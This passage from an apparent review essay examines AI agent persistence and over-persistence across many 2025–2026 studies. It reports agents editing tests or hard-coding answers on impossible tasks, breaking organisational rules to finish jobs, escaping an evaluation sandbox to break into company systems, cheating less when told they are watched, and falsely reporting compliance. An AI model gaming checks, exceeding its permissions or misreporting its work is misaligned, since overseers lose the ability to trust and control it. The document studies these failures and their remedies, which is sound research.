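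Across seven models, average success on the main set of tasks fell from 84.1 per cent on the ordinary versions to 53.4 per cent on the altered versions. Success on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini solved slightly more ordinary tasks than Kimi 2.6 (94.5 per cent against 92.7) but far fewer altered ones (61.9 per cent against 74.7).

Many of the failures came after the agent had noticed something wrong. The researchers used a judge based on GPT-5.5 to label each step. By its labels, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 each recognised the change in about 80 per cent of attempts, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent of attempts and Grok in 47.1 per cent. The weaker models more often retried what had just failed, and then stopped early. The comparison probably favours GPT-5.5, because the researchers also used it to build the tasks and kept only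 those it could solve. Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered an average of 72 per cent of the lost performance, so most of the loss came from having to work out what had changed.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether training helps. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on equal numbers of tasks:

| Training | Ordinary tasks solved | Altered tasks solved | Altered as a share of ordinary |
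|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| GRPO, half ordinary and half altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both forms | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |

Practice on ordinary tasks made the model more capable but no better at coping with changes, relative to its overall skill. Including altered tasks in training more than doubled its success on new altered tasks, with almost no loss of performance elsewhere. This fits the result from the key-and-hammer game, since the untrained model already solved 7.1 per cent of altered tasks, so there were successes for reward to reinforce.

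Training the model to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying raised its success on altered tasks further, to 37.9 per cent. Adding rewards for particular patterns of labels helped little, and one such reward lowered success to 25.1 per cent. A model can evidently learn to produce more steps labelled as diagnosis without getting better at finding the fault.

Another training method, ECHO, raised success on altered tasks to 26.3 per cent using ordinary tasks alone, though it also raised success on ordinary tasks to 68.7 per cent. The altered tasks were harder for the model than the ordinary ones, so the GRPO comparison does not fully separate the effect of novelty from that of difficulty. A further run on unaltered tasks that the model failed as often as the altered ones would separate the two.

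## Does training make agents persist, and can they persist too much?

An agent that notices a failure may still quit, or it may keep going but only repeat what failed. Suppose three robots find the stairwell door locked. The first pushes it three times and stops, the second pushes it twenty times, and the third pushes it twice and then takes the lift. Counting attempts would rank the second robot as the most persistent, although only the third did anything likely to get it to the key.

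### Steps, recoveries and returns

The easiest way to measure persistence is to count the steps an agent takes before it stops, which catches obvious cases of giving up. For example, *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model qwen3.7-max was asked to carry out a whole research project. It wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for its next instruction and stopped after four turns, about 65 seconds in, without running any experiments.

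A high count is harder to interpret. *Termination Lag* (2026) recorded when coding agents first produced a correct fix. In its main settings, a median of 35 to 60 per cent of the steps in a solved run came after that point. The agents spent most of those steps checking and exploring, and sometimes broke the fix with a later edit. Some checking is sensible, because an agent can't know that its first fix is right until it has tested it.

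Run length also depends on the task. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), where models translate a logic textbook into a form a computer can check, the median failed attempt used four to six times as much reasoning text as the median successful one. The models may have persisted when they were stuck, or the harder items may have needed more text and also led to more failures. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) deals with this problem by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same item.

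Another measure is recovery, or how often an agent succeeds after hitting an error. This is closer to what people want from a persistent agent, but it depends on skill as well as persistence. An agent that knows five ways to install a missing program will recover more often than one that knows only one way, even if both are equally inclined to keep trying.

Researchers can also test whether an agent returns to its target after a disturbance. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes keeping a goal in place over many words of output from pursuing it past obstacles. The fairly small models in that study carried a goal along as they wrote, but they did not consistently pursue it when something got in the way. (The review by Zhu and Cai (2026), *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, uses "persistence" in yet another sense, for objectives, memory and credentials that last from one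 session to the next.)

Whether an agent was right to carry on depends on what it had found out by then. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests coding agents on tasks with faults, some temporary and some lasting. An agent stops too early if it hands the task back before retrying a temporary fault, or before it has enough evidence that a fault is lasting. It over-persists if it keeps issuing fruitless commands after the evidence shows that it needs outside help. A retry can therefore be right on one task and wrong on another that looks the same at first.

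Finally, an agent may run for a long time because developers make it continue, rather than because it learned to persist in training. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), for example, sends agents back to work whenever they stop early.

### Copying more of each demonstration

The most direct test of whether training changes persistence comes from Dang, Just and Jia's *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026). They trained four copies of Qwen3-8B on the same set of about 59,400 demonstrations, in which a stronger model completed computer tasks by typing commands. For each copy, they cut the demonstrations off at a different length, roughly 4K, 8K, 12K or 16K tokens. The shortest cutoff kept the beginnings of long tasks but left few examples of the stronger model handling problems late in a task.

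Each copy made eight attempts at every task in a test called Terminal-Bench. The researchers counted a success as a recovery if at least one command in the attempt had produced an error. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Cutoff | Tasks solved at least once | Successful attempts | Recoveries | Recoveries as a share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 24 | 78 | 61 | 78% |
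| 8K | 25 | 97 | 72 | 74% |
| 12K | 29 | 111 | 82 | 74% |
| 16K | 26 | 110 | 83 | 75% |

Recoveries rose by more than a third, but so did total successes. The share of successes that involved recovery hardly changed, so the totals alone are as consistent with a generally better agent as with a more persistent one. The researchers also classified successes on 36 tasks by hand, counting an error only if it was the pitfall that mattered for the task. By that count, the share rose from 39 to 44 per cent. Neither count includes attempts that hit an error and then failed, so neither gives a recovery rate.

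Individual tasks provide better evidence. One asks the agent to modernise an old Fortran program whose build always fails at first, so every success is a recovery. The four copies solved it in 2, 3, 3 and 7 of their eight attempts. The 16K copy averaged 12.9 steps per run on this task and the 8K copy 15.5, so successful recovery did not simply mean trying for longer. On another task, collecting data from a website, the 4K copy never recovered after seeing the main bug. It either dismissed the bug as acceptable or edited the final report instead of the corrupted data. Four of the 16K copy's five successes on that task were recoveries, one of them after 22 steps.

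On the same website task, the 8K copy succeeded all eight times, but the 16K copy only five. In its failed runs, the 16K copy often wrote a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either kept correcting it or introduced a new error that broke the program. In other failed runs, it checked its work only roughly and stopped too soon, leaving real defects.

Other signs of over-persistence are mixed. Successful runs averaged 10.8 steps for the 12K copy and 12.7 for the 16K copy, though the two copies did not solve exactly the same tasks. On a text-editing task, the 16K copy took 23.1 steps per run and the 8K copy 13.0, which fits the researchers' account, but the 4K copy took even more, at 28.3. With eight attempts per task, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance.

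Dang and colleagues explain why the benefit levels off with a bound on how far a copy trained up to step H falls short of the best possible imitator of whole demonstrations. Leaving out constants, it is

B(H) + √(C(H) / N)

B(H) is the error from never seeing the later steps, and it shrinks as H grows. C(H) measures how varied the situations in the training data are, and it grows with H because two runs of the same task look less alike as they go on. N is the number of demonstrations. The best cutoff H balances the two terms. The bound concerns imitation, not task success, and the researchers say it does not explain the over-persistence.

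They also trained first on the opening 8K tokens of every demonstration and then on the longer demonstrations up to 16K. This produced 123 successful attempts, compared with 110 for training at 16K from the start. Keeping only the three-quarters of the long demonstrations that the model found most predictable raised the number slightly, to 126. This approach resembles a curriculum from short to long, and the results suggest that the trouble at 16K came partly from how training introduced the long demonstrations. However, the two-stage copies also made extra passes through the data.

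None of these copies learned from reward, and all of them trained on equally hard tasks. The cutoff changed both how much of a teacher's behaviour each copy saw and how much training it got, since the 16K run took 51 hours and the 4K run took 10. The study is good evidence that an agent's persistence depends on its training, but it doesn't show whether training with reward on harder and harder tasks would have the same effect.

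### Persistence or inertia

Some apparent persistence may have little to do with pursuing a goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through tasks in a simulated household, a science laboratory and an online shop. They replaced the task description with "xxxx", left everything else unchanged and told the agents they could ask a question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol still took another action in 81 per cent of responses in the household, 37 per cent in the laboratory and 95 per cent in the shop.

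Agents were most likely to continue when the situation suggested an obvious next step. For example, if the history showed an agent picking up a phone and walking to a closed safe, the obvious next step was to open the safe. In household situations like this, GPT-5.6-Sol acted 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.9 per cent when it still had to choose an object or a destination.

An agent acting without instructions may be guessing a goal from its own history, but the guess can be circular. In one example, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey on a page selling curtains. It recognized that nobody had stated a goal, but inferred from its own click that the user wanted grey and decided to buy.

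The researchers then tested whether training contributes to this. They trained seven models on demonstrations and tested them at intervals by swapping the task for one that made the demonstrated next action wrong. For example, a page might still show blue selected as the obvious next click while the task now asked for red. They measured

A = responses that repeat the old action / all responses

In most settings, A rose as training went on, meaning that the models became more likely to do what suited the old task even though they had been given the new one. After the same kind of training, on demonstrations that began by restating the task, one model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

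*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found a similar gap between naming a goal and acting on it. Its agents had instructions to minimise emissions for a time and then maximise profit. Newer models consistently recognised when the goal had changed, but most did not reliably follow the new one.

A persistent agent and one acting out of habit can take the same long series of steps. Changing the target distinguishes them, because an agent persisting towards a target should then act differently. By this test, part of what the seven models gained was a habit of completing familiar sequences.

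The result has limits. The swap is artificial, since the agent sees a history of work on one task under the description of another and isn't told that anything has changed. Malformed responses count in the denominator of A, so some of the early rise could come from models learning to produce valid actions. Liu and colleagues also report that the models' attention to the task description fell as training progressed, but information about the task can still influence a decision through later parts of the text. Most importantly, the training was again mainly imitation. A small check with RL on a 4-billion-weight model also ended with more repetition and less attention to the task, but this is weak evidence because it comes from one small model.

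Inertia does not seem to be an unavoidable result of learning. The researchers added a training penalty for models that gave the demonstrated response too high a probability when the task was replaced with a similar one. For Qwen3-8B, this reduced repetition and raised average success on unfamiliar kinds of task from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent. Agents that checked the task more did better at it. Using random tasks instead of similar ones helped little, probably because the demonstrated response was already unlikely under an unrelated task.

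### When quitting pays

Sometimes it is sensible to drop a target even though it hasn't changed. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) gave five models a fishing game that an earlier team had designed for people. In each of 300 rounds, the player is offered crab, octopus and fish, and adds one of them to a net. A full net earns a point. The net holds only one kind of animal, so a player who switches kinds loses what's already in it.

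Suppose a net holds 33 units and already contains 15 of crab. If crab offers have fallen to 1 unit a round and fish offers are at 6, finishing the crab would take 18 rounds and starting again with fish would take 6, so the player should switch. If crab offers are at 4 and fish at 5, finishing would take 5 rounds and starting again would take 7, so the player should stay. Offers in the actual game also drift and sometimes jump, and the researchers searched through possible futures to work out the value of switching in each round.

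They used each player's choices to calculate how large the advantage of switching had to be before the player was as likely to switch as to stay. This score is 0 for a perfect player, positive for one who holds on too long, and negative for one who leaves too soon.

| Player | Persistence score | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative after leaving a poor goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 38.6 | 95% |
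| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.7 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.7 | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing from the table because it switched too rarely for the researchers to calculate a score. It abandoned its first choice in 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, kept switching and left nets half full.

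People over-persisted too, and filled nearly as many nets as the best model. Moderate over-persistence does little harm in this game. Leaving too soon seems far more harmful, though Centaur's low total also reflects its bad choices after it left. The table also shows why a persistence score should be read alongside a measure of success. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets because it picked worse alternatives.

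The study compares finished models, so it cannot show what made them differ. Developers had trained all five in different ways, and the researchers ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Gemini may resemble people because it learned from human text, or even from the original experiment's data, which were public. The study does show that models available in the same period ranged from almost never giving up to giving up too easily, so training evidently does not push all models to one level of persistence.

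### Did reasoning models give up?

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models worked less on the hardest puzzles than on some easier ones. If training on hard problems produced persistence, they should have worked longest on the hardest. They tested models including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles whose size they could increase. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

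As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning and accuracy fell gradually. Near the size where accuracy dropped almost to zero, they started to write less, although they usually had plenty of room to write more. The amount of reasoning fell most steeply in o3-mini and less steeply in Claude. When given the solution procedure for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same size.

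In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiment had measured the ability to write out long answers more than the ability to reason. Moving N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and each move takes about ten tokens to write. A full answer for 15 disks would need roughly 330,000 tokens, five times the limit of 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

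Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a boat under rules about who may be left with whom. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. An agent that gives up on such a puzzle is right to do so, and a test that scores this as a failure rewards over-persistence.

These criticisms explain only part of the effect. Claude failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which has an 11-move solution. Most models failed the Tower of Hanoi before nine disks, and eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the models stopped well before reaching their token limits, and suggests that they misjudged those limits. In an informal replication, one model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". It still stopped early, but more from a preference for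 short answers than from an inability to continue.

The sharp fall in accuracy could also happen without the model getting worse at individual moves, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. A model that gets every move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the number of disks, would solve the puzzle 73 per cent of the time with five disks, 53 with six, 28 with seven and 8 with eight. The fall in reasoning length is the part of the result that is relevant to persistence, but it need not mean that the model is giving up. A model that already knows the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi has little to think about and can go straight to writing out the moves.

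Newer models still show the fall in accuracy. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports it across nine kinds of puzzle, in models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning would degrade gradually, but the calculation above shows that even a fixed procedure with a small, constant error rate would not.

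Effort no longer changes with difficulty in one consistent way. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the complexity of the plan in a block-stacking puzzle, and the model kept succeeding. On hard mathematics, *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) found that some models' failed attempts got shorter across four levels of increasing difficulty. Their average length fell from about 102,000 to 74,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, from 79,000 to 55,000 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 31,000 to 20,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models also changed strategy more often per thousand tokens on harder problems, as if they were dropping each idea sooner. For GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, the average length of all attempts did not fall.

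Other models give up only after a great deal of work. *TopoBench* (2026) examined 900 attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at spatial puzzles and found that the model never explicitly gave up before about 22,000 tokens. When it did give up, it was usually near its limit, after its reasoning had deteriorated.

More reasoning effort can also make agents perform worse. *CLASHarness* (2026) raised the reasoning setting of ten models operating a computer. Five improved, four stayed level and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5 to 3.0 per cent. Gemini got into repetitive loops and ran out of its 20 permitted steps in 92 per cent of its failed rounds, so it had become more persistent if persistence is measured by counting words or steps.

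Developers trained these models with different data, rewards and length limits, and have since released stronger ones, so the results count only against the simple claim that RL on hard problems always makes an agent work harder as problems get harder. Nobody tested the same models before and after such training, so the results don't show that it fails to increase persistence.

### Intermittent reward and rewarded effort

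Training can also affect how long animals persist. A rat that has received food for only some of its lever presses usually keeps pressing longer after the food stops than a rat that received food every time. Psychologists have known about this partial reinforcement effect since the 1930s.

The effect is surprising if learning just averages past rewards. Under the rule from the slot machines, V ← V + α(r − V) with α at 0.1, a rat that always got food has an estimate of 1 when the food stops, and a rat that got it half the time has an estimate of 0.5. The first estimate takes 22 presses to fall below 0.1 and the second takes 16, so the rat that got food half the time should quit first.

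It makes more sense if the rat is working out whether the lever has stopped giving rewards. Suppose levers break 1 per cent of the time. If a working lever gives a reward nine times in ten, two failures in a row make it slightly more likely than not that the lever has broken. If a working lever gives a reward half the time, it takes seven failures in a row. The rat persists longer with the second lever because each failure is weaker evidence that the lever has broken. A network with a memory can learn to weigh evidence like this, as the meta-RL networks did, so one would expect intermittent reward to make it persist longer too. Such persistence is reasonable under the training conditions, but it becomes over-persistence when the agent moves to an environment where failure is stronger evidence that trying again won't work.

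John Capaldi proposed another explanation in the 1960s. When food comes only intermittently, it often arrives just after a run of failures, so the rat learns to respond when it remembers having failed. This explanation applies fairly directly to agents trained on outcome reward. If an agent fails twice, tries a third way and succeeds, training strengthens the third try along with everything else in the attempt. An agent that trains only on tasks it completes without setbacks is never rewarded for trying again. By this mechanism, harder tasks help only if they cause setbacks within attempts that eventually succeed. A task that is hard because the agent has one guess and usually guesses wrong would teach it nothing about recovery.

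In experiments with rats and people, subjects rewarded for hard work on one task later worked harder on a different task than subjects rewarded for easy work. Robert Eisenberger's explanation, set out in a 1992 review as the theory of learned industriousness, is that effort is normally unpleasant and that pairing it with reward makes it feel less so.

That mechanism has no obvious counterpart in a network. An extra step lowers a network's reward only if its developers add a penalty for it, so there is no dislike of effort for reward to reduce. The behavioural finding that effort rewarded on one task spreads to others could still hold for another reason. In some runs of the key-and-hammer game, the habit of switching tools did spread from one problem to others, but only among problems that shared one pattern. Eisenberger's tasks differed from each other much more.

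By default, agents lose no points for taking more steps, so their incentives differ from an animal's. Suppose an agent has failed, another try would work 5 per cent of the time, and only the final result counts, with 1 point for success and 0 for failure. Stopping scores 0 and trying again scores 0.05 on average, so training favours trying again until the step limit. If each try loses the agent 0.1 points, stopping is better. POET's walkers lost points for falling, so they learned to freeze.

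The same arithmetic suggests how reward could produce over-persistence. When further tries never succeed during training, group-relative methods such as GRPO get no signal from success and, without a penalty for extra steps, no signal against continuing. The agent's behavior in those cases then depends on what it learned from tasks where trying again succeeded.

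## What do persistent agents do when a task cannot be completed as set?

Suppose the only key is in a room that the porter has told the robot not to enter. The robot can keep searching elsewhere, break into the room, or stop and report that it needs permission. The last is the right choice. On most tasks, persistence and skill are hard to separate because both lead to more successes. Here even a highly skilled robot can't succeed without breaking the porter's rule, so its choice shows its disposition.

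Ordinary outcome reward never favours stopping to report that a task can't be completed. Suppose that out of eight attempts, five search until time runs out, two stop and report, and one breaks in and gets the key. GRPO then reinforces the break-in and discourages the honest reports as much as the pointless searches. If no attempt breaks in, all eight score zero and training changes nothing. On tasks that can be completed, only attempts that carry on to the end earn reward, so such training can strengthen only continuing, unless extra steps lose points.

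### Tests that no correct program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) is a set of coding tasks that an agent can complete only by cheating. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and SWE-bench, which asks for fixes to real software projects, and changes the tests to contradict the written description of the task. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 where the description implies 4. In the "conflicting" version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5. Agents are told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are flawed. An agent that passes the tests has therefore broken its instructions.

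GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote programs that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass, or that returned a different answer when given the same input a second time. On a solvable task, this readiness to try another approach would count as useful persistence.

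More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded from a different set of tests that training techniques substantially affect cheating and that raw capability is not the only cause, as quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

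Newer models also differ widely. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench half of ImpossibleBench. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 per cent. All the cheating was on one-off tasks. These figures cannot be compared directly with those from 2025, because Ghosh allowed three submissions instead of ten and gave the agents different tools. Ghosh also left out the SWE-bench tasks, on which earlier models cheated most. Fortune (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trying to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess its abilities.

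A high cheating rate doesn't necessarily mean that agents cheat because they refuse to give up. In Ghosh's experiment, the median cheat came on the model's fourth turn, and in 16 of 55 cases the model wrote the cheat into its first version of the program, before running any test. When a cheating run was compared with a non-cheating run, the cheating run had the longer streak of failed tests about 52 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Ghosh did this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is exploratory. Repeated failure seemed to matter a little in the 2025 study, where allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33 to 38 per cent. Impossible coding tasks therefore mostly measure whether a model will satisfy the test at the expense of its instructions, and only partly how it responds to setbacks.

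### Telling agents to finish the job

*Unfinished-Bench* varies persistence directly. Its 97 scenarios take place in seven simulated organisations, including a payments company and a university. In each, a user gives the agent a routine job and leaves. A rule protects one item in the job, such as a payment without a required signature. The agent cannot finish without breaking the rule, and nobody is available to grant permission. It can either do the permitted part and report what is left, or break the rule and finish.

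The researchers put the rule either in an internal document that the task pointed to or in the user's request. They ran each task with and without a push to continue. The push consisted of general instructions to complete work, a sentence in the request telling the agent not to stop "until it's fully done", and up to six reminders if it stopped early. Each reminder made clear that it came from software, not the user. A program then checked whether the protected item had changed, so the score did not depend on the agent's own account.

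The study covered 12 models with public weights and 13,968 runs. The models fell into two groups, and the table gives the percentage of runs in which agents broke the rule:

| Models | Rule in document, no push | Rule in document, push | Rule from user, no push | Rule from user, push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 32.2 | 43.6 | 4.7 | 8.5 |
| Six with the most violations | 61.0 | 80.2 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
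| Other six | 3.4 | 7.1 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The push raised the violation rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, but the rise was statistically significant in only 14. With the push, the violation rate for document rules ranged from 1.0 per cent for GLM 5.3 to 89.7 per cent for gpt-oss-120b. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rate for these rules fell from 3.1 to 1.5 per cent, which could be due to chance.

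Missing a rule was rarely the reason an agent broke it. In 98.3 per cent of the violations of document rules under the push, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used one of the organisation's work tools. In a sample of these runs, the agent had written the rule down before acting in 87 of 98 cases. The agents most often gave the user's goal as their reason for breaking a rule.

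In one scenario, Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures but had only one. It first stopped and reported the missing signature. After the second reminder, it noted that an emergency payment option was meant for payments a bank had returned, then used that option anyway. When the user had stated the same rule in the request, the model did not pay even after six reminders.

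This persistence came from instructions rather than training, and the researchers did not test models trained to work for long periods. Even without those instructions, violations of document rules ranged from 0.5 to 66.0 per cent across models, a far larger gap than the instructions' average effect of 11.4 percentage points. Differences in how developers built and trained the models therefore probably matter more than the instructions, but the experiment cannot show which differences.

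### When an ordinary error gets in the way

*Agent Meltdowns* (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do after everyday errors, such as a missing file, a dead web link or a refused permission, when nobody is trying to mislead them. In 1,244 of 1,920 runs with an error (64.8 per cent), the agent did something the researchers classed as medium or high risk, such as searching well beyond the request or contacting strangers. At least half the time, it did not tell the user. Raising the models' reasoning effort did not make unsafe behaviour less frequent.

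The researchers also ran the same tasks without errors and found that exploring in response to an error was associated with unsafe behaviour. But their categories also include false claims and unsafe advice to the user, so the total does not measure over-persistence alone. A language model did the labelling, and it agreed with human experts on how serious a behaviour was in about 89 per cent of the cases they checked.

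These tests put obstacles in an agent's way, so they do not show how often agents go too far in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a much lower rate from the company's internal use, where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses. Anthropic concluded that the model did this to complete the user's task. The figure covers only what monitoring caught, and most everyday requests probably don't involve a blocked task.

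### The tasks OpenAI's models had never solved

During an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists persistence on seemingly impossible tasks as one of four causes, along with reward hacking, unauthorised communication and agents adopting one another's goals.

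The evaluation had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. These made up 22 per cent of the evaluation but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

This is strong evidence that the trouble occurred mostly when agents were stuck. It is weaker evidence that they would have behaved well on easier tasks, since agents that finish quickly have less time to misbehave. A record of failure also does not prove that a task is impossible. Most of the agents had already obtained, by cheating, an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted. They wrongly believed that the scoring required more, so many continued without gaining anything.

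### Evidence from training

OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that reward then reinforced it. OpenAI did not compare that run with one without opportunities to cheat.

In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used RL to train gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks that it could pass by cheating. Its cheating rate on ImpossibleBench's LiveCodeBench tasks, which were not part of the training, rose from 3 to 38 per cent. Other copies of the model had first learned principles that included never gaming an evaluation, but they still learned to cheat.

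Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, found something similar with a larger model trained in 80 environments that it could exploit. The model then tried to succeed by harmful means in simulated tests, but appeared well behaved where nothing was clearly grading it.

In both studies, RL made agents more likely to use forbidden means to get past an obstacle. But the training tasks rewarded those means, and neither study varied the tasks' difficulty. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave eight models the same twenty coding tasks and found that more of them tended to cheat on tasks at the edge of their abilities. The models had already been trained, so the result doesn't show whether training on hard tasks taught them to cheat.

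### Removing broken tasks

The simplest remedy is to remove any training task that cannot be completed honestly, since only cheating can earn reward on it. Developers who have a correct solution can run it against the tests, and if it fails, the tests are wrong. Even established benchmarks need this check. Ghosh found that one of the supposedly sound LiveCodeBench tasks had a test that contradicted its description, and that agents had changed their programs to pass it.

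However, many open-ended tasks have no known solution. An agent that succeeds honestly in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row, so developers cannot reliably tell a broken task from a very hard one by a long record of failure. If they removed every unsolved task, they would lose some of the hard tasks they wanted the agent to learn from.

Removing broken tasks also does not teach an agent to stop. If every training task has a solution, the agent never experiences a task where carrying on has no chance of reward, but users will still sometimes ask for things that cannot be done.

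Another option is to remove the opportunity to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, successful cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved honest performance, but it only stopped agents from cheating by editing the tests.

### Rewarding an honest report

OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary. Its account of the incident gives no results for this training. The locked-room example shows what such a reward could do and how it could go wrong.

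Suppose an honest report earns 0.5 points. Among the same eight attempts, the two reports get an advantage of +0.71 and the five pointless searches get −0.71. But the break-in, which still earns a full point, gets +2.12. Training would strengthen reporting, but it would strengthen breaking in more. If the grader also detects the break-in and gives it nothing, the reports get +1.73 and the other six attempts get −0.58. Rewarding honest reports therefore works much better if the grader also checks how the agent reached its result.

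The reward could also teach agents to give up too soon. If every report of failure earned 0.5 points, an agent would score more by reporting than by trying whenever its chance of success was below 50 per cent. Developers could avoid this by rewarding a report only if the task is broken. Suppose the agent thinks the task is broken with probability b, and it would succeed 40 per cent of the time if the task were sound. Reporting then earns 0.5b on average and continuing earns 0.4(1 − b), so the agent should report only when b is above about 44 per cent. To train an agent this way, developers need tasks they know are broken, which they can make deliberately, as Zhong and colleagues did.

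The closest experimental evidence comes from changing agents' instructions, not their reward. Zhong and colleagues let agents end an attempt by flagging a faulty task for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell slightly.

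The wording of instructions made a large difference too. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 per cent under a strict one that told it to stop if the tests were flawed. Under the same strict prompt, o3 still cheated 33 per cent of the time. Ghosh added single sentences to the instructions for Sonnet 5.5 and tested each version on the same 60 impossible tasks:

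| What the added sentence told the model | Tasks on which it cheated |
|---|---|
| (no sentence added) | 22 |
| An AI reviewer would read the transcript | 8 |
| A person would review the work | 6 |
| The session was being recorded | 6 |
| Not to write special cases for the tests | 1 |

Performance on the original tasks did not change. These models could evidently stop cheating when told to, so they already stop honestly at times, and reward could strengthen that behavior.

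Telling a model not to cheat doesn't always reduce cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on an Anthropic system card, gives cheating rates for impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface. An instruction against cheating lowered the rate for Claude Mythos Preview from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6 per cent) than without it (24.0 per cent).

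Agents that cheat do not always report it. In Ghosh's experiment, Sonnet and Opus did not mention any of their 52 cheats while working. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the three models disclosed all 55 of theirs, which suggests that simply asking can help. But when UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not always admit to them, and called them wrong in fewer than half of cases. In *Unfinished-Bench*, 60 of the 178 sampled violations under the push ended with a report that falsely claimed the agent had followed the rule. A grader that relied on the agent's own account would sometimes reward a false report.

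### Capping effort

Developers can also limit how long an agent works. OpenAI's account gives this some support, since agents using an extremely large amount of reasoning were mainly responsible for the incident, and some tried riskier strategies as they reasoned more. In the ImpossibleBench study, limiting agents to one submission slightly reduced cheating but lowered the success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 83 to 80 per cent.

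Other results suggest that a cap would fail to prevent many violations. Half of the cheats in Ghosh's experiment came by the fourth turn, too early for any practical limit to prevent. In 439 pairs of runs in *Unfinished-Bench*, the agent broke the rule only in the run with the push, and in half of these pairs it did so before receiving any reminder. Removing the reminders would therefore have prevented at most half of these violations.

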